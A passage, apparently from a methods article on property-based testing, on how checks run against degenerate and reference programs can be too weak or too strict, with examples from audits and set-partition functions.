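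The trial on the degenerate program, by contrast, encourages stricter properties, and a tester can easily make them too strict. Requiring exactly the reference's output is the safest way to reject every wrong answer, but it also rejects other correct ones. The audit found 169 recorded repairs that differed from the reference on a case in the bug report. A model reviewed them and classified only 60 as wrong, or 6.9% of all the repairs the audit examined. It classified 91 as harmless, often because they differed only in ordering or formatting, and left the rest unclassified.

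The trial on the reference can't detect this kind of excess. Wang and colleagues strengthened the postconditions of 72 specifications in ways that the reference programs still satisfied. Their tests detected none of these changes, because every correct output in the tests came from the reference program. A tester can get examples of other acceptable behaviour from a second correct program that works differently, such as an unstable sort when the reference is stable.

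Sometimes the reference is wrong. While Braquehais and Runciman were refining properties for a function that lists all the ways to divide a set into groups, their tool reported that the original function violated one of them. The property was correct, but the function, which Runciman had written to avoid sorting its results, returned them in the wrong order in some cases. When a reference fails a new check, the tester should find out why before deleting the check.

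A check can pass both trials and still close only one small gap. In the merging task, requiring a non-empty output whenever at least one input is non-empty rejects the program that returns the empty list, but it accepts one that always returns [0]. The tester should therefore rerun the whole list of degenerate programs after each repair.
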